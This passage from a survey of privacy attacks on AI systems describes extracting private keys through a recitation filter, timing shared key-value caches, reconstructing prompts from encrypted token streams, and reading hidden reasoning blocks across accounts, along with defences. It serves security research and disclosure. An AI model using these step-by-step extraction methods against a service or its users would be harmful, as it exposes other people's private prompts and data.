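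Unrelated records can weaken such signals. In another test, the attacker planted ten copies of an image and looked at the size of the cluster that a poisoning defence put them in. A cluster of only ten showed that the original image was absent. Larger clusters often contained other images, and the attacker was right only 70% of the time when it concluded that the original was present.

In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to private data that never enters the training set. A hospital might use its own scans only to choose similar public images, then train a model on the public ones. The attacker plants a public image that the hospital will select only if a particular private scan is present. The image has an odd caption, which leaves a detectable mark on a model trained on it. In the worst case, with 100 private satellite images guiding the choice,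 the attack detected 21.4% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. To save computing power, the researchers did not train a new model for every trial. They showed separately that five planted images left a mark on models with training sets of up to a million, then checked whether the selection step picked the planted images.

In one test of selection by image similarity, adding noise to the selection step at ε = 10 reduced the share of members identified from 98.4% to 1.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve at that false-positive rate. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result, since ε = 10 allows an attacker's odds to rise about 22,000-fold.

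### Rare words in a tokenizer's vocabulary

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A generally rare string becomes a token only if the tokenizer's training text contains it often enough. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes "TheNitromeFan" and "SolidGoldMagikarp", both Reddit usernames.

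Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover even a model's secret vocabulary. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. The attacker states a fact, repeats one string many times, and then asks for the fact. If the string is a single token, the fact stays within the limit and the model answers correctly. If the string takes two tokens, the repetitions push the fact beyond the limit. Each query therefore reveals one bit about one string. Recovering GPT-2's entire vocabulary this way took about 820 million queries, but finding how it splits a particular text into tokens took only about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

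Many companies publish their tokenizers to let customers check their bills, so an attacker can often skip this step. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use a tokenizer's vocabulary to infer whether a whole dataset, such as the posts from one website, was in the training text. The attacker trains tokenizers with and without the dataset and compares their vocabularies with the target's. Against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, the best attack had an AUC of 0.771, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Larger vocabularies leaked more because they have room for rarer strings.

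Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain which tokens give a dataset away. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary. If it appears 50,000 times elsewhere, its presence is no evidence about any one website. If it appears about 200 times elsewhere and 900 times on one forum, its presence is strong evidence that the forum's posts were included. In their simplified model, the strength of the evidence from a token is

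P(B + f ≥ θ) / P(B ≥ θ)

where B is the uncertain number of occurrences elsewhere, f is the number in the dataset and θ is the threshold. The ratio is close to 1 for common strings and large for strings that are rare elsewhere but frequent in the dataset.

An attack based on this reasoning had a higher AUC than the best earlier one and needed 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers instead of 96. At a 1% false-positive rate, it improved on the earlier attack for large vocabularies but not for some small ones. Removing rare tokens weakened the signal, but it also changed how the tokenizer split the dataset's text, which an attacker who expected the defence could detect. None of the defences reduced the attack to chance at the vocabulary sizes of commercial models.

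Many tokenizers also come with a merge list, which records the order in which the tokens were created. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate the proportions of different languages and of code in the training text. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that language models don't need the list after training, so an operator could withhold it, which should make the proportions harder to recover. Withholding the list would do little to hide the use of a particular dataset, according to Jain and colleagues' analysis, because that evidence is in the vocabulary itself.

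The vocabulary is a modest leak when the tokenizer's training text is public. The leak would be more serious if the tokenizer were trained on medical records, where a rare string might be a patient's name.

### What a blocked answer confirms

Some operators add a filter that stops a model from repeating its training text. If the system produces a passage, that passage cannot be on the filter's list. If the passage doesn't appear, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may have generated other text. Debenedetti and colleagues distinguished these cases by repeating the passage many times in the prompt, which makes any capable model likely to continue it. If the passage still doesn't appear, the filter has almost certainly blocked it. An attacker can also compare the outputs with and without the filter where users can switch it off.

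They tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with millions of users, without knowing how its filter worked. They took code from randomly chosen updates to tqdm, a popular software library, and tested whether Copilot would write it with the filter on. Copilot could write all the code added after October 2021, while the filter appeared to block much of the earlier code. They concluded that GitHub had last collected the training data around October 2021, the same cutoff as other OpenAI models had at the time.

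The test directly dates only the filter's list, not the training data. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the filter as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code. GitHub (2023) announced an updated filter that checks suggestions against an index of public code on its site. GitHub now refreshes that index every few months, so the same test today would probably reveal the date of the last refresh. The agreement with OpenAI's other models suggests that the filter's list and the training data came from the same collection in 2021, but the test alone can't prove it.

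Other systems explicitly report why the model stopped writing. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *FinishReason* lists "RECITATION" among the reasons a Gemini model may stop. This label is useful to developers, but an attacker can also use it to see clearly why the output stopped.

### Recovering private keys the model had never seen

A yes-or-no answer about a passage is much more dangerous when an attacker can build up the passage piece by piece. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenSSH private keys, files that let their holder log in to a server. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, a filter that blocked every 20-token sequence in the models' training data. They added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list but not to the training data, so the model could not have memorised them.

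The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker starts with the standard header that opens every such key file.
2. The attacker adds a candidate for the next token and tests whether the filter blocks the result.
3. If it does, the attacker keeps the token and starts on the next one. If it doesn't, the attacker tries another candidate.
4. When no candidate works, an earlier token must have been wrong, so the attacker goes back and tries a different one.

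The filter is an oracle that confirms one small piece of the secret at a time, like the receiver in Vaudenay's padding attack. Each test was right more than 99.9% of the time, but with over 10,000 possible next tokens, even one error in 1,000 could leave about ten wrong candidates beside the right one. The attack could recover from such errors by backtracking, and it reduced the number of queries by trying the most common tokens first.

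The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 queries per key on average, or roughly 660 for each of a key's 512 bytes. The success rate was almost the same for a model with 125 million parameters as for one with 2.7 billion, which makes sense because the keys were in the filter and not in the weights. For the same reason, private training would not have helped.

The experiment shows that a filter can leak secrets the model doesn't have, but its conditions favored the attacker because the filter matched text exactly and queries were unlimited. The attacker also needs to know how the secret begins, which is predictable for every private key but for few private letters.

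The secret must also be on the filter's list. Copilot's index covers only public repositories, so an attack on it would mostly recover text that anyone can look up. The exception is code that someone published by mistake and then deleted, which GitHub says the index can still match until the next refresh. But a filter that looks for approximate matches over about 150 characters would give less precise answers than the one in the experiment. A filter that blocks private text has to store some form of that text to recognise it, so an operator who wants one faces a harder choice.

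### Rejected queries and other users

Attackers who try to fool an image classifier often send many slightly altered versions of one picture. Blacklight, a defence against this, stores a fingerprint of every query from every user and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one. An attacker can therefore submit a picture and learn from a rejection that someone has probably sent it before. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 simulated past queries and 1,000 other images, and it correctly identified which were which in every case.

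An attacker can use this leak only to confirm a guess. The attacker needs a close copy of the picture, and the test goes into the log, so the filter should always reject a repeat. The leak matters most when the existence of a query is sensitive, for instance if someone has submitted a known photograph to a medical service. Keeping a separate log for each user would close the leak, but an attacker could then spread the altered pictures over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but they did not test this.

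They point out a similar problem with services that store every text a model writes so that teachers or publishers can check whether a document came from it. Anyone who can use the checker can also test whether the model wrote a particular text for another user.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a dependency between users inside the model itself that leaked far more. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts. Under one routing method, each expert chooses a limited number of tokens from a batch that may contain several users' requests, so one user's tokens can displace another's and change the answer the other user gets. Yona and colleagues recovered a victim's entire prompt from a two-layer version of the Mixtral model, using about 100 queries per token. The attacker had to get these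 queries into the same batch as the victim's prompt, which would be difficult on a busy public service.

### Why deduplication can void a privacy guarantee

DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, limits each record's influence only within the dataset it receives. If a filter runs first, one record in the original data can change many records in the filtered data.

Take the near-duplicate attack with 256 planted images. If the target is absent, all 256 stay. If it is present, the filter removes nearly all of them. The original datasets differ by one record, but the datasets that reach DP-SGD differ by about 256. The guarantee allows a factor of e^ε for each record, so with δ at zero, a difference of m records allows

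e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(mε)

At ε = 1 and m = 256, the limit is e^256, which is no protection at all.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 128 privately trained models. They estimated the real ε of the whole system from the success of their attack.

| ε claimed for the training step | Estimated lower limit on ε for the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

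These estimates must rely on statistical assumptions beyond counting errors, because under the cautious Clopper–Pearson method, even a flawless attack on 128 models of each kind would establish an ε of only about 3.2 at 99% confidence. That would still be enough to refute a claimed ε of 1 or 1.5, and the argument about 256 records doesn't depend on any measurement. DP-SGD worked correctly, since its guarantee was true for the filtered dataset. But the people whose data the operator collected would naturally assume that the guarantee applied to the original dataset.

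An output filter breaks the guarantee more directly. If it blocks exact copies of training text, a single record determines whether the system can produce a passage, no matter how much noise the operator added during training.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated records leak much more, even with private training. When no attacker plants records, deduplication almost certainly prevents more leakage than it causes.

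### Analysing the whole pipeline

A sound guarantee has to start from the data as the operator collected it and account for every later step that uses it. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate the extra cost of ordinary, non-private steps. They ask how many other records one record can affect and how far it can move them. For a simple release with Laplace noise, and with the scales of the data and the function set to 1, deduplication raises ε to

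ε(1 + p)

where p is twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. If no group has more than five records, p is 10 and an ε of 0.1 becomes 1.1. Replacing the records in each group with their average is much cheaper, because each record moves only a short distance. If near-duplicates are at most 0.01 apart, the same ε rises only to 0.11.

The result holds only if the operator can be sure that no larger group exists. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-duplicate attack makes their limit useless, since one record can then affect almost the entire dataset. They think such datasets are usually of no practical interest. That seems fair for untampered data, but an attacker who can plant records can create such a dataset deliberately.

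Hu and colleagues offer a remedy called propose-test-release. The operator proposes a limit, estimates with added noise how many records would have to change before the data exceeded the limit, and releases a result only if that number is high enough. The noise prevents a refusal from revealing much about any one record. Hu and colleagues work this out for a data-compression method and say it carries over to other steps. The guarantee covers every possible dataset, though an attacker could still plant records to make the operator refuse.

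Another option is a filter that doesn't create the problem. In the filter for unusual records designed by Modi and colleagues, each record's score depends on the other records only through the privately trained model. They prove that datasets differing by one record before this filter still differ by at most one afterwards, so the original ε remains valid. The filter can't compare records directly, so it can't perform ordinary deduplication.

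*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording of a guarantee matters. It describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD, at ε ≤ 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion. The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, formed after Google had sampled the documents and packed them together. It does not cover the tokenizer, which Google had trained without differential privacy. A long document can span several sequences, and the sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Ignoring δ, seven copies of one sequence would have a combined limit of ε = 14, which allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of up to about 1.2 million.

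The measured leakage was far lower. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found none that it completed from memory, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had completed some. Removing the repeated documents would strengthen the guarantee for each person, but only if Google also accounted for the removal step.

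## Leaks from encrypted traffic and shared caches

VaultGemma's guarantee covers training records but not users' later conversations with the model. Two kinds of attacker can learn about those conversations without access to the weights. Someone watching the network can study the size and timing of encrypted replies. Another customer of the same service can time their own requests to find out whether anyone has recently sent a particular text.

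### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides the text of a message but adds only a roughly constant amount to its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model generates it so that the user can start reading. An observer of the encrypted traffic therefore sees a sequence of message sizes and arrival times that follows the text almost word by word. The observer would learn little if the server sent each reply as a single message.

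Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed how to read token lengths from this sequence. Many assistants sent the whole reply so far with each new token, so an attacker only had to subtract each message's size from the next. If four successive messages are 201, 206, 211 and 219 bytes long, the last three tokens have 5, 5 and 8 characters. Most tokens include the space before the word, so the reply "I need more details about your rash." produces the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1.

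The observer could be on the same Wi-Fi network or work for an internet provider or a government. They don't need to break the encryption or interfere with the connection, so neither the user nor the service can detect them.

### Guessing the words

Many sentences fit the same lengths. Weiss and colleagues point out that there are at least 795,600 grammatical ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. To deal with this, they trained a language model to translate lengths into text.

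1. The attack splits the sequence wherever a token has length 1, which is nearly always a punctuation mark, and joins short pieces until each segment is roughly a sentence.
2. One model guesses the first segment. Assistants often open with stock phrases, which makes this segment the easiest.
3. A second model guesses each later segment from its lengths and the guess for the segment before.
4. Each model makes several guesses, and the attack keeps the one that the model considers most probable.

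Weiss and colleagues took their training data from the 570,000 general inquiries in a public collection of GPT-4 dialogues, and set aside 10,000 replies for testing. They scored each guess by its similarity in meaning to the original, up to a maximum of 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. They chose this threshold after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences revealed the topic of the originals.

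By that standard, the attack succeeded on 53% of first segments. Similarity was above 0.9 for 27% of them, and 13% matched character for character. When Weiss and colleagues counted every segment of the replies, the success rate fell to 38%, and the share with similarity above 0.9 fell to 9%.

The 0.5 threshold counts some guesses as successes even when they get important details wrong. In one such case, the attack turned a sentence about alcohol harming liver function into one about alcohol harming sleep. In another, it replaced mental focus and productivity with weight loss and inflammation. An observer who acted on such guesses would often be wrong about the medical problem, so the 27% figure better indicates how often the attack recovers words.

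The attack succeeded on 30% to 53% of first segments in live traffic from OpenAI's and Microsoft's browser-based assistants. OpenAI's programming interface sent tokens in pairs, which cut the rate to 18%. The attacker's training data mattered even more. The rate fell from 53% to 28% on subjects outside the training collection, and it was only 5% for a model trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies.

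### What the length of an answer reveals

A service can avoid leaking individual token lengths by sending the whole reply at once. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that the number of tokens still leaks. A model takes about the same time to write each token, so an observer can estimate the count from the delay before the reply arrives. The paper assumes the observer sees only this delay and the total encrypted sizes of the request and reply, but knows what task the service performs and can use the service as a customer.

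The first target was the language of a translation. Tokenizers average more bytes per token in some languages than in others. A 120-byte reply might take 30 tokens in one language, or 4 bytes per token, and 60 tokens in another, or 2 bytes per token. The attacker sends 1,000 requests per language to learn its typical bytes per token and ratio of output to input length, then finds the language that best matches the victim's traffic.

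With 50 translations from the same user, the attack identified the right language 76% to 83% of the time on three models running on a rented server. In tests on one of these models where the attacker knew the exact token counts, accuracy rose from 48% with one translation to 82.5% with 50.

The second target was a yes-or-no classification, such as whether two arguments agree. Many services ask the model to explain its answer, and the explanations for one answer tend to be longer than those for the other. The attacker learns a cutoff from 200 requests and guesses the victim's answer from which side of the cutoff the reply falls on. These guesses were right 74.7% of the time against GPT-4o over the internet.

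The leak is modest, since random guessing would be right half the time. If both kinds of error are about equally common, one observation roughly triples the odds, which would raise a 1% suspicion to about 3%. The test also favoured the attacker, because the prompts contained sample explanations whose lengths exaggerated the model's natural tendency. In tests on a smaller open model, Gemma2-9B, with exact token counts, the attack succeeded about 79% of the time with such samples and 63% to 67% of the time with samples of equal length.

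Timing was much harder to use on GPT-4o than on the researchers' own machines. The correlation between delay and token count was at least 0.987 for the local models but only 0.37 for GPT-4o, whose speed varied with its load. The attacker compensated by sending requests every minute to measure the current speed.

### Recognising a topic

An observer can look for everyone asking about a forbidden subject without recovering their words. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this narrower goal in *Whisper Leak* on 28 models from major providers, using the legality of money laundering as the target topic. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each to every model 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted messages and trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering questions from the unrelated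 ones. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings that were not in their training data.

The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and a random one would score about 50% here. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The best scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

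About half of the conversations in the experiment were on the topic, whereas a real observer would be looking for something rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results for 10,000 ordinary conversations per target. They projected that an observer could catch 20% of the targets with 100% precision for 17 models, and 50% with the same precision for eight of those models.

These projections come from a much smaller test. For four models, projected precision at 50% recall was 10.5%, which a single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations would produce. A run with no false alarms among 2,300 conversations gives a projection of 100%, but at 95% confidence it can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 1 in 800. At that rate, an observer would get about 13 false alarms per target, and only 1.5% of flags would be correct at 20% recall. The consistent results across models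 make a rate that high unlikely, and McDonald and Bar Or urge caution about the projections. The projections still don't establish whether an observer could trust a flag in a large population.

The experiment also tested a very narrow topic. Most of the 100 versions were rewordings of the question of whether money laundering is illegal, which tends to produce similar replies. Recognising every conversation about political dissent would be harder. But the attack improved as the training data grew, and an observer could combine several conversations from one person.

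*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to 60,000 conversations with 10 models and to 2,838 tasks that AI agents carried out in groups. Rewording the prompts weakened the traffic patterns that identify a model but did not remove them. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could still tell what kind of task the group was doing.

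### Predictable text arrives faster

Many services speed up text generation with speculative decoding. A small, fast program proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. A predictable phrase such as "United States of America" can arrive in one burst, while an unusual name arrives one token at a time. The pattern of bursts depends on the text, so it leaks information about the text even if every message has the same size.

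Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reprints the abstracts of two papers on this leak. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr identified the topic of conversations on open-source systems with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell particular messages apart or infer the user's language. An attacker who could interfere as well as observe was able to recover phone and credit card numbers from messages to open-source systems.

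The other paper, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Across four versions of speculative decoding, accuracy was 78% to 100% when the model's output varied little and 24% to 99.6% when it was more random. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) combined the bursts with token sizes to infer private attributes in medical and financial applications. They were right 71% to 92% of the time on an open-source server and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT.

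How much the bursts reveal depends on the service. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of ten medical topics a conversation covered, using only the number of tokens in each burst. They were right 73% of the time for DeepSeek's chatbot, which predicts several tokens at once, but 11% of the time for GPT-4o, about the same as guessing.

### Rebuilding a whole conversation

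*NetEcho* also describes an attack on encrypted traffic that tries to recover both the user's prompt and the reply. The attacker first uses the victim's application to collect thousands of conversations and their traffic patterns, then finds the ones whose traffic is most similar to the victim's. A local language model writes a reply on the same subject that fits the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the prompt. The attacker can send each guess to the service, compare its traffic with the victim's, and use the best match to improve the next round of guesses.

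Zhang, Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% on medical and legal conversations, again counting any similarity above 50% as a success. This threshold is almost meaningless for the medical data, because every prompt followed the same questionnaire and the stored prompts that the attack retrieved already had an average similarity in meaning of 94% before it refined them.

Character-level similarity better indicates how many words the attack recovered. For legal text from DeepSeek's chatbot, which exposed individual token lengths, the recovered replies scored 0.90 out of 1. For GPT-4o's API, which usually sent two tokens together, they scored 0.49, compared with 0.42 for the retrieved examples. The attack could therefore recover much of the wording from DeepSeek's chatbot but improved little on the retrieved examples for GPT-4o. It also needs an application whose users ask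 similar questions, such as a symptom checker.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) concludes that the batching and padding used by major providers largely stop existing methods of reconstructing dialogue. This is compatible with the *NetEcho* results, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked programming interfaces and applications with weaker protection, not the fully padded chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

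### Padding, batching and filler

Operators can add random text to each message to disguise its size, send several tokens together, or mix in fake messages. The table shows how well each measure worked against Whisper Leak on GPT-4o mini, whose traffic was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
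| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger jumps |
| Fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Batching removed most of the risk for most other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, but they could not explain why it did not do the same for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent tokens in batches of about 18 and still scored 84%.

Microsoft, where McDonald and Bar Or work, says it verified that padding on its Azure service reduced the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. That conclusion is plausible when targets are rare, even with an AUPRC of 92.9%. A version of GPT-4o mini with a similar score in the main experiment had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall, with one target in 10,000 conversations. If one conversation in ten were a target, the same error rates would make about 96% of the flags correct.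 Padding of this strength may therefore protect a large population much better than it protects someone the observer already suspects.

Sending the whole reply at once hides the sequence of lengths, but the attacks in *Time Will Tell* still work. To stop them, an operator would have to delay and pad every reply to match the longest one expected. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated that hiding the translation language this way would increase average response time by 93% for one model and about 13% for two others. Padding the text as well would make it 67% to 108% longer. For classifications, they tried asking for a 60-word explanation, which reduced the attack's success on GPT-4o from 88% to 62% but had no effect on Gemma2-9B.

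Many providers have adopted partial defences. Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024, and most had patched their systems within a month. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other companies' AI products, began padding replies that March. OpenAI and some other companies patched their own chatbots but not the programming interfaces that other developers use. After McDonald and Bar Or reported Whisper Leak in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral adds a similar one. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

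A provider's padding protects only its own connection. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API receives the padded or batched reply on its server, then sends the text to its customer over a second connection. Common web frameworks send the text one token at a time. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues built such a chatbot on GPT-4o, they could identify which of ten topics a conversation was about from its encrypted traffic about 90% of the time, compared with 73% to 81% for traffic directly from OpenAI's API.

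Microsoft's check of its own service is still the main public evidence that the 2025 repairs work, and no independent retest from 2026 appears to be available. Researchers did, however, test several defences for shared caches that year.

### Prompts that someone else has already sent

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token, producing intermediate results called keys and values for each token. These depend only on the text up to that point, so a server can save them in a key-value cache and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The server then answers the second prompt faster. This saves a lot of computation when thousands of requests start with the same long instructions.

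*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how servers find a match. They divide a prompt into blocks and give each block a label that depends on its own tokens and on the label before it:

h₀ = H(block 0), h_j = H(h_{j−1}, block j)

The hash function H turns text of any length into a short label. Two prompts get the same label h_j only if they are identical from the first token to the end of block j. The label does not identify the customer, so if customers share a cache, one customer's prompt can match another's.

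An attacker with an ordinary account can therefore submit a text and measure how long the first token of the answer takes to arrive. An unusually fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. The query filter in the previous section leaked the same kind of information through its rejections. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, and the server's load and hardware.

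### From one match to a longer prompt

The timing test can in principle recover a prompt one token at a time, much as the attack on an output filter recovered private keys. If the attacker knows how a prompt begins and the cache can match any number of tokens, the attacker can try each possible next token and keep the one that makes the match longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token secret takes at most 5 million tests if every test gives the right result, instead of a search through 100,000^50 possible texts. Using a language model to suggest likely continuations can shorten the search much further.

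Large blocks make guessing harder. The serving program vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens by default, and the attacker gets no confirmation until all 16 are right. This makes guessing arbitrary text infeasible, but it gives little protection to a form in which the attacker knows everything except a name or a diagnosis.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, list how many requests earlier attacks needed. *Early Bird* needed about 113 per recovered token, using a predictor trained for the purpose, and *SpliceLeak* needed as few as 63. *InputSnatch* needed 300 to 600 requests to learn the server's timing before it could test the fields of a prompt. At 113 requests per token, recovering a 100-token prompt would take about 11,300 requests. The victim's text must stay in the cache throughout, and Sun and Xiao report that providers keep cached text for five minutes to 24 hours. Finishing within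 five minutes would take about 38 requests per second.

Each test also leaves the attacker's own candidate in the cache, so if the first result is unclear, a repeat test on the same server may be fast only because of the earlier attempt. These obstacles make recovering a full text much less realistic than confirming one the attacker already has.

### Reading a match from other requests

Sun and Xiao found a more reliable way to answer that simpler question than timing the test request itself. A server processes waiting requests in steps, and each step can handle only a limited number of tokens. When a cached prompt saves work, every request behind it moves forward in the queue, so the attacker can time those requests instead.

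Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens per step. The attacker sends a 1,024-token candidate followed by 100 new tokens, and then a second request of 1,948 tokens.

- If the cache holds the candidate, the server processes only the 100 new tokens. The second request exactly fills the rest of the step.
- If it doesn't, the first request takes 1,124 tokens. The last 1,024 tokens of the second request have to wait for another step, and its answer arrives about 70 milliseconds later.

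Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of giving that answer when it isn't. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. On an idle server with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack had an advantage of about 0.99 with four requests, and even a match of 16 tokens was enough. Timing the test request itself gave an advantage of only 0.07 for a match that short.

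They then added other users' traffic from a public record of requests to Microsoft's Azure service. With the server running at up to half its capacity, a more elaborate version of the attack, using 20 to 176 requests, reached an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. In 782 trials where the text was not cached, the attacker wrongly reported a match once. Based on their conservative bounds, a positive answer would be right at least 62% of the time if 1 candidate in 100 were cached, and at least 14% of the time if 1 in 1,000 were.

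In a more practical test, the victim queried a system that looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim was asking and tried to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the server's load, compared with 25% for guessing. The passage reveals roughly what the question was about.

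The researchers did all of this on their own servers. The attack became less reliable when several servers shared the traffic, and at high load the victim's text often dropped out of the cache. With four servers taking requests in turn, a single test of a 1,024-token text was barely better than guessing.

### Hiding cache hits or separating the caches

Several proposed defences keep a shared cache but try to hide which requests benefit from it. Sun and Xiao tested these defences against their own attack.

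| Defence | Attacker's remaining advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a cached answer until it looks uncached | 0.96 to 0.99 | Users lose the faster answer |
| Random delays with a 20-millisecond spread | About 0.99 for matches of 1,024 tokens or more | Small delays |
| Random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds | 0.1 | Very slow answers |
| CacheSolidarity, which restricts a block after another customer first reuses it | About 0.98 | Some reuse lost |
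| A separate cache for each account | 0 under their assumptions | No reuse between accounts |

Delaying the cached answer fails because the requests queued behind it still finish early. CacheSolidarity permits the first match between customers, and this attack needs only one. The marks it uses to restrict later matches also leak information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

*Mirage* (2026) describes a more thorough way to disguise a cached answer. Delaying only the first token is unsafe because the model keeps generating tokens, which then arrive in a burst that reveals the cache hit. Mirage delays the whole reply by the same amount and holds groups of responses until a short quiet period has passed. To hide rare slow answers too, it delays the first token to about the 97th percentile of normal uncached times, so nearly every user waits longer than the average uncached request would take.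 Sun and Xiao did not examine Mirage, so it is unclear how well it would hide the time saved by requests further back in the queue.

Sun and Xiao also prove that no clever delay can preserve the full benefit of sharing. If a customer gets faster answers because of other people's prompts, the customer can observe the difference and learn something about those prompts. Let ε be the largest advantage that the system allows an attacker (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy), k the number of other accounts that sent a text, and R the range of possible benefits. The average benefit that a customer gets from that text is then at most

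R × k × ε

If answers take between 0 and 10 seconds, one other account sent the text, and the permitted advantage is 0.01, the customer can save at most 0.1 seconds on average. If the permitted advantage is zero, the customer saves no time, and only the provider can benefit from the skipped work.

Separate caches for each account are therefore the most dependable fix. They are also easy to add, because the server only has to include a secret value for each account in the first block's label, and vLLM already has an option for this. But the server must then process a popular text again for every account. On Sun and Xiao's hardware, that took about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and 300 milliseconds for 4,096.

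According to Sun and Xiao, commercial providers generally restrict each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. This stops strangers with separate accounts from testing each other's prompts, but many people reach a model through a reseller or an application that sends everyone's requests from a single account. Sun and Xiao found such services merging their customers' identities. The provider cannot distinguish these customers, so only the reseller or application can supply the separate keys needed to keep their prompts apart.

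## Leaks of hidden reasoning through encrypted blocks

A similar failure to separate customers affected the encryption that major providers use to protect a model's hidden reasoning. In 2026, researchers found that the providers' servers would decrypt one customer's reasoning for a different customer, in a different conversation, and often for a different model.

### Why providers send out text that customers can't read

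A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hide this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and show customers at most a summary. They do this partly to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A trace is better training material than an answer because it contains the intermediate steps, dead ends and corrections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists distillation from reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised copying. A trace can also contain private data or harmful details that the model left out of its answer.

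The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Storing every reasoning trace would cost the provider money, and some customers choose to have the provider retain nothing. The server therefore encrypts the trace and sends it to the customer as a block of unreadable text. The customer's software sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model.

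The cryptographer Matthew Green examined these blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, May 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected any block that Green had altered but accepted unaltered blocks in other conversations and from other accounts. This suggested that each company protected all its users' reasoning with a single key. In one test, a model on a second account mentioned a social security number that it could only have got from a block created on the first. But when Green had told the first model to keep something secret, models that later received the block mostly obeyed that instruction too.

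Green also found a side channel that needs no decryption. A model may reason about a secret even if it is told never to reveal it. If one value of a secret bit makes the model reason longer than the other, the size of the block, the reported number of reasoning tokens and the response time all reveal the bit. Green extracted secrets from test applications this way. Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in either finding, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce them.

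### A cheaper model as a decoder

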